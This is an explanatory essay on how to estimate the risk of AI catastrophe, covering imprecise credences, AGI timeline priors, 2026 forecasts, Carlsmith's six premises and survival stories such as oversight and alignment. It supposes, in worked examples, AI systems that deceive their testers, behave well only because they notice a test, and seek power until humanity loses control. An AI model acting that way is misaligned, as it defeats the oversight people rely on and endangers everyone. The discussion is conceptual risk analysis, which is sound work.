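Some philosophers think a credence can be a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 white ones, and another holds 100 red and white balls in unknown proportions. A conventional Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour would give drawing red a credence of 50% for both urns. A defender of imprecise credences would give 50% for the first and a range, perhaps from 0 to 100%, for the second.

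An imprecise credence works like a committee whose members each have a precise credence and update it by Bayes's theorem. You are more confident of one claim than of another only if every member is. Suppose the members' credences in an AI catastrophe this century run from 2% to 20%. Some members will think a catastrophe more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with 7 red balls in 100, and others will think it less likely, so you have no view on which is more likely. Many people would find this a more honest description of their state of mind than a single figure such as 4.1%.

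The starting range has to be narrower than 0 to 100%, because a person who used the full range to express complete ignorance would never learn anything from evidence. The odds would run from zero to infinity, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio would not change that.

Someone with a narrower range can learn from evidence, but evidence sometimes widens the range, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a sealed report records whether an AI system deceived its testers. Ann hasn't read it, and her credence that the system deceived them ranges from 10% to 90%. A colleague who has read the report tosses a fair coin out of Ann's sight. He says "match" if the coin landed heads and the system deceived its testers, or if it landed tails and the system didn't. Otherwise he says "no match".

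Before he speaks, Ann's credence in heads is exactly 50%. If he says "match", the coin landed heads only if the system was deceptive, so her credence in heads becomes 10% to 90%. It becomes the same range if he says "no match". She knew in advance that either answer would make her precise credence very vague, and she might even pay him to keep quiet.

Defenders of ranges answer that the message tied the coin to something Ann knows little about, so her belief about the coin ought to become vague. Something similar could happen with real evidence about AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a committee's credences in catastrophe run from 5% to 10%, and a new system behaves perfectly in a safety test. The 5% member finds this reassuring, uses a likelihood ratio of 1/2, and drops to 2.6%. The 10% member suspects that the system noticed the test, uses a ratio of 1.2, and rises to 11.8%. The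 range has widened, which seems reasonable when people don't know how to interpret the result.

The more serious difficulty is that a range can fail to guide choice. Suppose someone offers Ann a bet that wins $15 if the system was deceptive and loses $10 if it wasn't. At 10% she should expect to lose $7.50, and at 90% to win $12.50, so her range doesn't settle whether to take the bet, and she may refuse. She may also refuse the opposite bet, which wins $15 if the system wasn't deceptive and loses $10 if it was. But taking both bets would earn her $5 whether or not the system was deceptive. Anyone with a precise credence would take at least one of them, because the first is worth taking above 40% and the second below 60%. The philosopher Adam Elga used a pair of bets like this to argue that credences should be precise.

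Ann could adopt an extra rule, such as always acting on the worst case in her range. She would also refuse both bets under this rule, unless she considered them together. For AI, she would always act on 20%, so the 2% at the other end of her range would never affect what she did.

### Why the range might stay wide

A wide range of estimates would be acceptable if evidence would eventually narrow it. According to a 2026 argument, evidence won't do so for unprecedented catastrophes. A probability is "canonical" in this argument if people who start from different but reasonable scientific assumptions reach roughly the same figure once they have the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because everyone accepts the same physics and each new observation of an orbit is relevant to the estimate. The probability of AI catastrophe is non-canonical because people disagree about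 which mechanism will operate.

Suppose that on a gloomy view of AI the risk is 80%, and on a hopeful view it is 1%. One person gives the gloomy view 90% of her credence, and another gives it 10%. Their totals are 72% and 9%. If both views fit the history of AI so far equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither person has to move. To bring the second person to where the first one started, they would need evidence 81 times more probable on the gloomy view than on the hopeful one. (These numbers are invented too.)

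Preferring simpler theories may not help two people agree, because people who think in different terms find different things simple. On this argument, their views are like two programming languages, and a disaster that takes a few lines to describe in one might take pages in the other. New evidence can even widen their disagreement. If an AI finds thousands of unknown security flaws, one person may see a more dangerous system and the other a better way to fix software.

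Defining catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential creates a further problem. However long a loss lasts, people might still recover later, so no one can confirm that it is permanent. Two careful forecasters could therefore use slightly different tests for permanence and estimate the probabilities of different events. Forecasts of extinction, or of the death of a tenth of humanity within a few years, don't have this problem.

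One objection is that people can predict things that have never happened. The inhabitants of a planet that had never been hit by a meteor wouldn't call their chances unknowable if they saw a rock the size of the Moon approaching. The reply is that they would understand gravity and collisions from other cases, whereas we have no agreed account of how a superintelligent AI would behave.

The weaker part of the argument is its assumption that both views fit the past equally well. People who disagree about AI sometimes make different predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect AI to be much more persuasive than trained humans, and Hackenburg and colleagues then found that it beat champion debaters. This makes the more hopeful view of human abilities a little less credible, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligent AI would turn against us. Opinions will probably converge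 slowly and incompletely. The argument shows only that a precise credence may reflect a person's starting assumptions more than facts about AI, not that it is irrational to hold one.

### Acting without an agreed number

A Bayesian can reply to all of these critics that we still have to act. A government that waits until the experts agree has chosen to do nothing in the meantime, which is worse than acting if the risk is above a threshold that depends on the decision.

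*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the usual formula for expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the average loss if it happens. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without some safety measure, L the loss, f the fraction of the risk that the measure would remove and c its cost. The measure lowers the expected loss by p × f × L, so it is worth adopting if that exceeds c, or in other words if:

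p > c / (f × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the cost of the measure divided by the loss it would avert. To use it, we only need to know whether p is above or below this value.

Suppose a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity counts as a loss of $100 trillion, and that each of three measures would remove a tenth of the risk. The averted loss per measure is then $10 trillion. The table compares someone who puts the risk at 2% with someone who puts it at 20%. All its figures are illustrative.

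| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | At 2% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% | adopt | adopt |
| $1 trillion | 10% | reject | adopt |
| $3 trillion | 30% | reject | reject |

They disagree tenfold about the risk but agree about the cheapest measure and the most expensive one. A person whose credence is a range from 2% to 20% could also decide on those two easily. She would be undecided only about the $1 trillion measure.

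People who agree on what to do gain little by arguing over whose estimate is right. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, wonders whether the "ritual exchange" of such estimates helps start serious conversations about regulating AI or helps people avoid them. When people disagree about what to do, it may be more useful to examine how they reached their estimates. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions used to calculate the risk.

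The break-even probability depends on how much a measure reduces the risk, which is also uncertain. If the $100 billion measure removed only 1% of the risk, its break-even probability would be 10%, and our two people would disagree about whether it was worth the cost too. If it made catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, no probability would justify it.

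It is also hard to say what p should be. It can't be a forecast that already counts on governments to act, like the one the politician misread. We can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody intervened, but a commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. The commenter concluded that probabilities are useless here, which goes too far. To judge a particular measure, we need the risk if governments don't adopt it and everything else goes as we expect, which is well defined even though it is hard to estimate.

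### When values matter more than the estimate

The largest decision of this kind is whether to build very powerful AI at all. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, work out how much risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept for faster economic growth. In their model, the economy grows by 1.75% a year without AI that takes over from human decision-makers. With such AI, humanity either dies at once or enjoys much faster growth forever. The planner should be indifferent when the risk equals 1 − W₀ / W_A, where W₀ is total welfare without the AI and W_A is total welfare if the AI turns out well.

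Here are three of their results, all of which discount future welfare by 3% a year:

| Value of extra wealth | Growth with AI | Highest acceptable risk | At 2% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same welfare | 30% | 45% | build | build |
| Each doubling adds the same welfare | 5% | 8.7% | build | don't build |
| The benefit approaches a ceiling | 30% | 0.28% | don't build | don't build |

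The first and last rows assume the same growth and differ only in how much people gain from becoming very rich, yet the acceptable risk changes by a factor of about 160, compared with the tenfold gap between 2% and 20%. Growiec and Prettner prefer to assume that this gain has a ceiling, in which case even the superforecasters' 0.38% would be too high. They advise caution about the results because they infer humanity's attitude to extinction from how individuals weigh present and future consumption, and the two might have little to do with each other.

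The value of L causes similar trouble. The formula for expected loss doesn't determine what humanity's future is worth, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges. Counting everyone who might ever live could easily make L a million times larger, and the break-even probability of the $1 trillion measure would fall from 10% to one in 10 million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however improbable his existence is. They worry that even without counting future people, a baseless estimate of 1% could lead governments to stop AI development.

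AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* still accepts expected-value reasoning for biological risks. It cites a 2019 report that warned of a pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. The report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At $2 for everyone on Earth, that is about $15 billion a year, against an economic loss of more than $4 trillion. If preparation prevented the whole loss, it would break even at a pandemic probability of roughly 0.35% a year, or one such pandemic every 285 years. We can compare that rate with the history of pandemics, but there is no such history for superintelligent AI.

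Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. These policies are a sensible start because nearly everyone can support them, but they could be far too weak if the risk were 20%. A government that adopted only these policies would reject the $1 trillion measure in the earlier table, and so would act as if the risk were below 10%, even if no official had stated a probability.

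## How to spread credence over arrival dates and kinds of system

The 4.1% estimate was a weighted sum with invented weights. To do better, we need credences for when superintelligent AI will arrive and how its makers will build it. There are no past cases to count, so we have to get these credences some other way.

### Equal shares for equal ignorance

The oldest proposal is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal credence when we have no reason to favour one over another. This works for a die whose six faces look alike. For AI, the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If they are that superintelligent AI arrives this century and that it doesn't, each gets 50%. If we split arrival into "by 2060" and "after 2060", each of the three possibilities gets 33%, so the credence that it doesn't arrive this century drops from 50% to 33% even though we have learned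 nothing. If we list the century's eight remaining decades separately, including the current one, that credence drops to 11%.

The course notes in the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* show how the principle of indifference leads to contradiction. Suppose you know nothing about an object's colour. It is either red or not red, so red gets a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get 1/2, for a total of 3/2. Using only the finest division of the possibilities avoids this problem for a die, but we can divide a century into ever shorter periods, and nobody has a complete list of the ways to build a superintelligent AI. The principle therefore helps only if we already have a reason to treat the items on a particular list as equally probable.

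### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace applied indifference to an unknown rate of success instead of a list of outcomes. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes his rule as the oldest Bayesian account of this kind of reasoning after Bayes's own. Laplace used it to calculate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. To apply the rule to AI, we count failures instead of successes.

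Suppose that researchers have the same unknown chance p of succeeding each year, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k. The average of this over all values of p is:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

We can get the same result without calculus from a picture in Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*. The place where a first billiard ball stops sets the success rate. Each trial is another ball, which counts as a success if it stops to the left of the first. All k trials fail exactly when the first ball is the leftmost of the k + 1 balls. Every order is equally likely, so the chance of this is 1 / (k + 1).

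After n failures, the chance that the next m trials also fail is the chance of n + m failures divided by the chance of n failures, or (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(success in the next m trials) = m / (n + m + 1)

AI researchers usually date their field to a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. One of its main aims has been artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person. After 70 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 24 years, by 2050, is 24 / 95, or about 25%.

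The choice of a year as the unit looks arbitrary, and it sometimes changes the estimate. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022), Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One counts the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. The other counts each year as a trial and gets 10/21, or about 48%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend t / (T + t) instead, where T is the length of the quiet period and t the length of the forecast. This formula gives 50% here and doesn't depend on the unit. For AGI by 2050 it gives 25.5%, almost the same result as Laplace's rule, because 70 years is a long record.

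The start date and the prior matter more. Counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, leaves only 26 years of failure and raises the chance of arrival by 2050 to 47%. Counting from 1956 with the Jeffreys prior, which is as defensible a way to represent ignorance as Laplace's even spread, gives about 14%.

### Counting doublings instead of years

A year may also be the wrong unit, because progress could depend on computing power rather than time. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) starts from the computing power that a dollar bought in 1956. By 2020, computing had become about 100 billion times cheaper, and OpenAI had spent around $4.6 million on computing to train its language model GPT-3. Together, the lower price and higher spending amount to about 59 doublings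 of computing power in 64 years.

That is nearly one doubling a year, so counting in doublings gives about as many past failures as counting in years. The two counts differ in the number of trials still to come. Suppose, with invented figures, that there have been 70 doublings by now and there will be two a year until 2050. That gives 48 more trials, and by Laplace's rule, the chance of success is 48 / 119, or 40%. If money or electricity runs short and there is only one doubling every two years, there will be 12 more trials and the chance is 14%.

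### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that its initial probabilities are far too high. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research projects usually take would have given much lower probabilities.

He therefore chooses the chance of success in the first year by looking at comparable projects, and then updates on the failures since. If the first-year chance is 1/N, the simplest version of his formula is:

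P(success in the next m years) = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. Raising N from 2 to 300 has the same effect as adding 298 imaginary years of failure to the record.

| First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2050, after 70 years without it |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 25% |
| 1/50 | 17% |
| 1/100 | 12% |
| 1/300 | 6.1% |
| 1/1000 | 2.2% |

Davidson's comparisons point to different values of N. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers reached, with a median time of 75 years. From these he gets an optimistic first-year chance of 1/50, and a conservative one of 1/300 to allow for failed projects, which the list omits. Technologies that transform society are so rare that he puts the chance below 1/130. Mathematicians have about a 1/170 chance of solving a particular notable conjecture in any given year, though he doubts that building AGI is much like proving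 a theorem. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300, and calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

The record since 1956 favours Davidson's version over Laplace's. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 70 years of failure was 1/71. Under Davidson's version, which puts the chance of success in the first year at 1/300, it was 81%. The likelihood ratio is about 57, so someone who was evenly split between the two in 1956 should now give Laplace's rule less than 2%.

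The calculations so far give no credence to AGI being impossible. Arbital raises a similar problem with Laplace's treatment of the sunrise, which gave no special weight to the possibility that the sun always rises. If we give "impossible" an initial credence of 10% and otherwise use Laplace's rule, 70 years of failure raise that credence to 89%, and the chance of AGI by 2050 falls to about 3%. With Davidson's 1/300, the credence in impossibility rises only to 12%, and the chance by 2050 is 5.4%. The 70 years of failure are therefore strong evidence against AGI only for people who initially expected it to arrive quickly.

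Davidson's central estimate also assigns a 10% probability to AGI being impossible. He divides the rest equally between counting by years, by researchers' work and by computing power, and arrives at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give a chance of between 1% and 18% by 2036.

One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the report, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial" and that a probability for it is useless. Davidson answers that we can read his formula as a spread of credence over how much effort AGI will take, without any trials. This answers the objection to trials, but the spread still depends on choosing 1/300, and he admits that others could reasonably choose differently.

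### What forecasters expect in 2026

Davidson asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much work and computing went into AI each year, and that AGI hadn't arrived. He deliberately left out how capable AI had become. By 2026 this omits a lot of evidence, and forecasters who take it into account expect AGI much sooner.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the most cautious of the recent forecasts. Under its demanding definition of AGI, a system on the market must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would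 agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Metaculus uses a different definition. Its "general AI" has to be a single system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a human, according to a copy of the criteria on the prediction site Manifold. The median forecast on Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 by that October. Copies of Metaculus question lists from 2026 show dates between November 2030 and October 2032.

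The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*. It has mostly forecast milestones in the automation of AI research. One is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

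By November the group's dates were earlier still. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. Once it arrives, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They changed their minds because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

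All of these milestones fall short of superintelligent AI, so anyone who uses these dates has to add a further guess about the gap.

We can estimate how strong the evidence since 1956 would have to be to justify these forecasts. Combining the experts' 80% with their median date of 2050 gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, while Davidson's central first-year chance gives 6.1%. Raising 6.1% to 40% takes a likelihood ratio of about 10. For 2027 alone, his formula gives one in 370, and raising that to 50% would take a likelihood ratio of nearly 370. The milestones don't match exactly, so these comparisons are rough.

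A factor of 10 seems easy to defend. AI now does many kinds of intellectual work that no machine could do in 1956, and people have tended to underestimate its recent progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly all were too slow, with superforecasters and the general public among the slowest. For example, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes.

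A factor of 370 is harder to defend because it depends on benchmark trends carrying over to real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that they don't. The tasks that AI completes there are much shorter than the benchmark trends suggest, and he found that the gap grew between June and October. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi considers the new forecasts a step in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

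### Weights for kinds of system

The arguments about gradient descent and unintended goals concern large neural networks, so their effect on our estimate should depend on how likely superintelligent AI is to be a large neural network.

One way to set this weight is to estimate how long today's methods will stay dominant from how long they have been dominant already. Neural networks trained on large amounts of data have dominated AI since about 2012. Applying Sevilla and Erdil's formula to those 14 years gives a 93% chance that they stay dominant for one more year, 61% until 2035 and 37% until 2050. The chances fall to 90%, 50% and 27% if we start in 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The starting date is as arbitrary as it was for AGI, but both calculations support giving today's methods more weight if superintelligent AI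 arrives soon than if it arrives late.

However, these figures are for whether methods stay dominant, which is different from whether they lead to superintelligent AI. Someone who thinks current methods are close to their limit should expect that if superintelligent AI does arrive in 2030, it will be a new kind of system.

Another way is to favour designs with short descriptions. In a strict version, every extra yes-or-no choice halves a design's weight, so a design that takes three choices gets 1/8 and one that takes six gets 1/64. A commenter on *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* mentions the best-known prior of this kind, the universal distribution, which in the long run predicts almost as well as any rule a computer could follow. But that advantage requires plenty of data, and the first arrival of superintelligent AI is a single event. The weights also depend on the language of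 the description, as people who disagree about AI have found. And engineers choose designs because they work and are affordable, which has little to do with how short their descriptions are. I trust continuity more, at least for the next ten years.

Both methods share out credence only among designs that someone has thought of. Harford's mainframe planners made that mistake when they overlooked laptops. The remedy is to reserve part of the total for everything else. If r is the weight of this remainder, a the average risk from the designs we have considered and b the risk from the rest, then:

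conditional risk = (1 − r) × a + r × b

In the table, a is 5%, and all the numbers are again invented.

| Weight of the remainder | If its risk is 1% | If its risk is 5% | If its risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 5% | 7.3% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 3% | 5% | 28% |

The remainder makes no difference in the middle column, which assumes that unknown designs are as dangerous as known ones, but it largely determines the result in the last column. Two people who agree about every known design and both give the remainder 20% could still disagree about the conditional risk, with one putting it at 4.2% and the other at 14%.

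It is hard to say which column is right. An unfamiliar design might be more dangerous because safety researchers have developed their methods for today's systems. It might also be safer if people adopt it because they can understand and control it. Choosing the middle column for lack of an opinion either way would apply the principle of indifference again, which is no more reliable here than it was for dates.

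Forecasters make similar allowances when they set dates. In the update before the November one, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought the group's model was too confident in giving an Automated Coder a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly because of "unknown unknowns". Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model. In their next update, both expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They had allowed for surprises that would delay AI, but were then surprised in the other direction. The credence we set aside for unknown designs could be skewed in the same way if we allowed only for dangerous surprises, or only for reassuring ones.

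### Early arrival leaves less time to prepare

Someone can be very unsure when superintelligent AI will arrive and still have a precise estimate of the conditional risk. If she spread her credence in arrival over the whole century but thought the risk was 5% whenever it arrived, she could put the conditional risk at 5%.

More plausibly, the risk depends on the date, because an early arrival gives people less time to prepare. As an invented example, suppose the risk is 16% for arrival in 2030 and halves every 20 years as researchers learn to control AI, so that it is 8% in 2050, 4% in 2070 and 2% in 2090. If she gives each of these dates a 25% probability, the average risk is 7.5%. Although her dates span 60 years, the risk stays between 2% and 16%. Using only the midpoint of her dates, 2060, would give 5.7%, which is too low because the early dates raise the average more than the late ones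 lower it. If she raised the probability of 2030 to 55% and gave the others 15% each, the average risk would be 10.9%.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that much of the preparation they recommend would have to be "radically compressed" or would come too late if AGI arrives within four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect. thezvi knows of no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

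However, extra time helps only if people use it. A later arrival could even be more dangerous if computing power had by then become so cheap that many groups, including careless ones, could build superintelligent AI. Someone who expects this should assign a risk that falls more slowly with later arrival dates, or even rises.

The woman with the 4.1% estimate had also assumed that a later arrival would be safer, with a risk of 10% for arrival by 2035, 5% between then and 2060, and 3% after that. If she treated the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI as superintelligent and spread the probability evenly between its forecast dates, she would put the chances of arrival in these periods at about 14%, 40% and 27%. Her total would then be about 4.2%, almost unchanged. If the November forecasts persuaded her to raise the first chance to 70% and lower the others to 15% and 5%, her total would rise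 to 7.9%. Even if she became certain that superintelligent AI would arrive by 2035, it would rise only to 10%, and she could go higher only by deciding that an early arrival was more dangerous than she had assumed.

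## How to multiply and average uncertain steps

The woman with the 4.1% estimate can't get far above 10% without raising her conditional risks, which are invented numbers. To find better ones, people usually divide the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Two people who agree on the steps can still reach very different results, depending on how they multiply and average their uncertain estimates.

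### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is by Joe Carlsmith, who also made the argument about scheming that Belrose and Pope attacked. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems, which needn't be superintelligent, also make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.

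He gave a credence to each of six premises, assuming each time that all the earlier ones are true.

| By 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
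| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the total most. Carlsmith thought that training against visible power-seeking might work well, and that ordinary tests would expose many problems before anyone deployed a system. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the loss of human control, so he thought people might respond in time.

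He did not want readers to put much weight on these numbers. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he entered his lowest and highest plausible credences for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new credences for the premises. Becoming certain of the first premise would have raised the product only to 7.9%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about something besides the date. Small increases in several credences would have been enough to pass 10%, since raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the product to 10.4%.

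### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about a 2% chance of surviving all six. Trump won the nomination the following summer. One surprise doesn't prove that a 2% forecast was wrong, but the method was doubtful. A candidate who has survived five stages is clearly stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the sixth should be higher than 50%.

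Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". Almost anything looks improbable if we list enough things that have to happen first. Carlsmith cites the fallacy and discusses how his own argument might commit it.

One danger is that people don't really imagine the earlier premises being true before they estimate the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers are either careless or careful, with a 50% chance of each, and that a catastrophe requires three failures. Each failure has a 90% chance if developers are careless and a 10% chance if they are careful. Considered on its own, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct figure is:

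0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

The first failure is evidence that developers are careless, so it raises the chance of the second to 82%. The second failure then raises the chance of the third to 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the correct probability that all three failures happen, about 36.5%.

An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. A trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into acting, which would lower the credence in Carlsmith's fifth premise. But that much damage would also show that people had ignored smaller warnings, which would raise it. Carlsmith has to allow for both effects in his 40% for that premise.

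Another danger is that the product depends on how finely we divide the path. People are reluctant to give any uncertain claim a credence close to 100%, so extra premises tend to lower the product. Six steps at 80% each give 26%. If someone splits each step in two and gives each of the twelve halves 80%, the product falls to 7%, although the path hasn't changed. To keep it at 26%, each half would need about 89%.

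Carlsmith tested himself by compressing his argument into three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product was again about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

The conclusion can also be true when some of the premises are false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like this. He left out catastrophes in which people misuse an AI that obeys them, so his figure is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

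Long products can still be valid, because some events require many things to go a particular way. A forecaster who estimates the probability of "AI takes over" in one step may overlook how many, a point Carlsmith also makes. The remedy is to estimate the same risk with different numbers of steps and investigate any disagreement.

### Adding routes that overlap

The opposite mistake is to list many routes to disaster and add up their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to an AI seizing power and 8% to a war between AI-controlled armies that destroys civilisation (invented figures). If both happen in 5% of futures, perhaps because an AI starts the war to seize power, the probability of at least one is 10% + 8% − 5% = 13%. Adding without subtracting the overlap would give 18%. A dozen routes at 10% each would add up to 120%, which is impossible for a probability.

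Critch and Tsimerman avoided this by assigning each disaster to the first category it fits. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* (2025), recommends doing the equivalent with probabilities by counting each route only in the futures where none of the earlier ones has happened. The correction makes little difference when the probabilities are small and the routes are nearly independent. For example, independent risks of 2% and 3% combine to 4.94% instead of 5%.

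Listing more routes to catastrophe can raise an estimate, just as listing more premises lowers one. Someone who gives every vivid story at least a 1% chance will reach 20% after twenty stories.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), turn the question round and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
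- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from the study of industrial accidents. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only if something passes through a hole in every slice. Let f₁ be the probability that the first layer fails, f₂ the probability that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on, assuming each time that all the earlier layers have failed. Then:

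probability of doom = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. This result changes greatly with the chance assigned to each layer.

| Chance that each layer works, if the earlier ones fail | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 30% | 24% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 70% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.01% |

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in these stories to rule out any significant risk. The table doesn't obviously support them, because 70% confidence in each story isn't extreme, yet it brings the risk below 1%. But 70% is much harder to justify for some layers than for others. Cappelen and his colleagues consider the next few thousand years, so a ban would have to last that long, even though every country would have an interest in breaking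 it. Oversight matters only if extremely powerful systems already want to destroy us, and then it has to work practically every time. Someone might give a technical plateau a 30% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 60% and oversight 20% (invented figures again). This person thinks we would probably align extremely powerful AI, but the risk is still 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 18%.

If we ask how humanity could survive AI, sceptics of catastrophe have to defend a story too. They can dismiss Carlsmith's path to catastrophe as speculative, but lasting global bans and flawless oversight are also speculative. But the calculation is much the same, because each of Carlsmith's premises gives us a way to survive if it is false. Adding another way to survive lowers the calculated probability of catastrophe just as adding a premise does, and the multiple-stage fallacy is as much of a danger here as it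 was for him.

The survival method overestimates the risk if we overlook a way to survive, while arguments like Carlsmith's underestimate it if we overlook a route to disaster. Dung therefore treats the first as giving an upper bound and the second as giving a lower bound, and recommends using both. If the lower bound were higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

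The idea is sensible, but both bounds depend on the credences that go into them. Carlsmith's 5.1% and the 6.25% from four even chances don't establish a narrow range, because the 6.25% only illustrates the method and covers thousands of years, while Carlsmith's figure covers only the period to 2070.

Dung's example of an overlooked way to survive is a world with many superhuman AIs, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. In their *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are willing to add this as a fifth story. They also accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You consider illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and if the friend stays away, the reason will probably be on your list. We can trust that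 list because we have been to so many parties. Nobody has lived through the arrival of extremely powerful AI, so we have less reason to trust a list of four or five ways to survive it.

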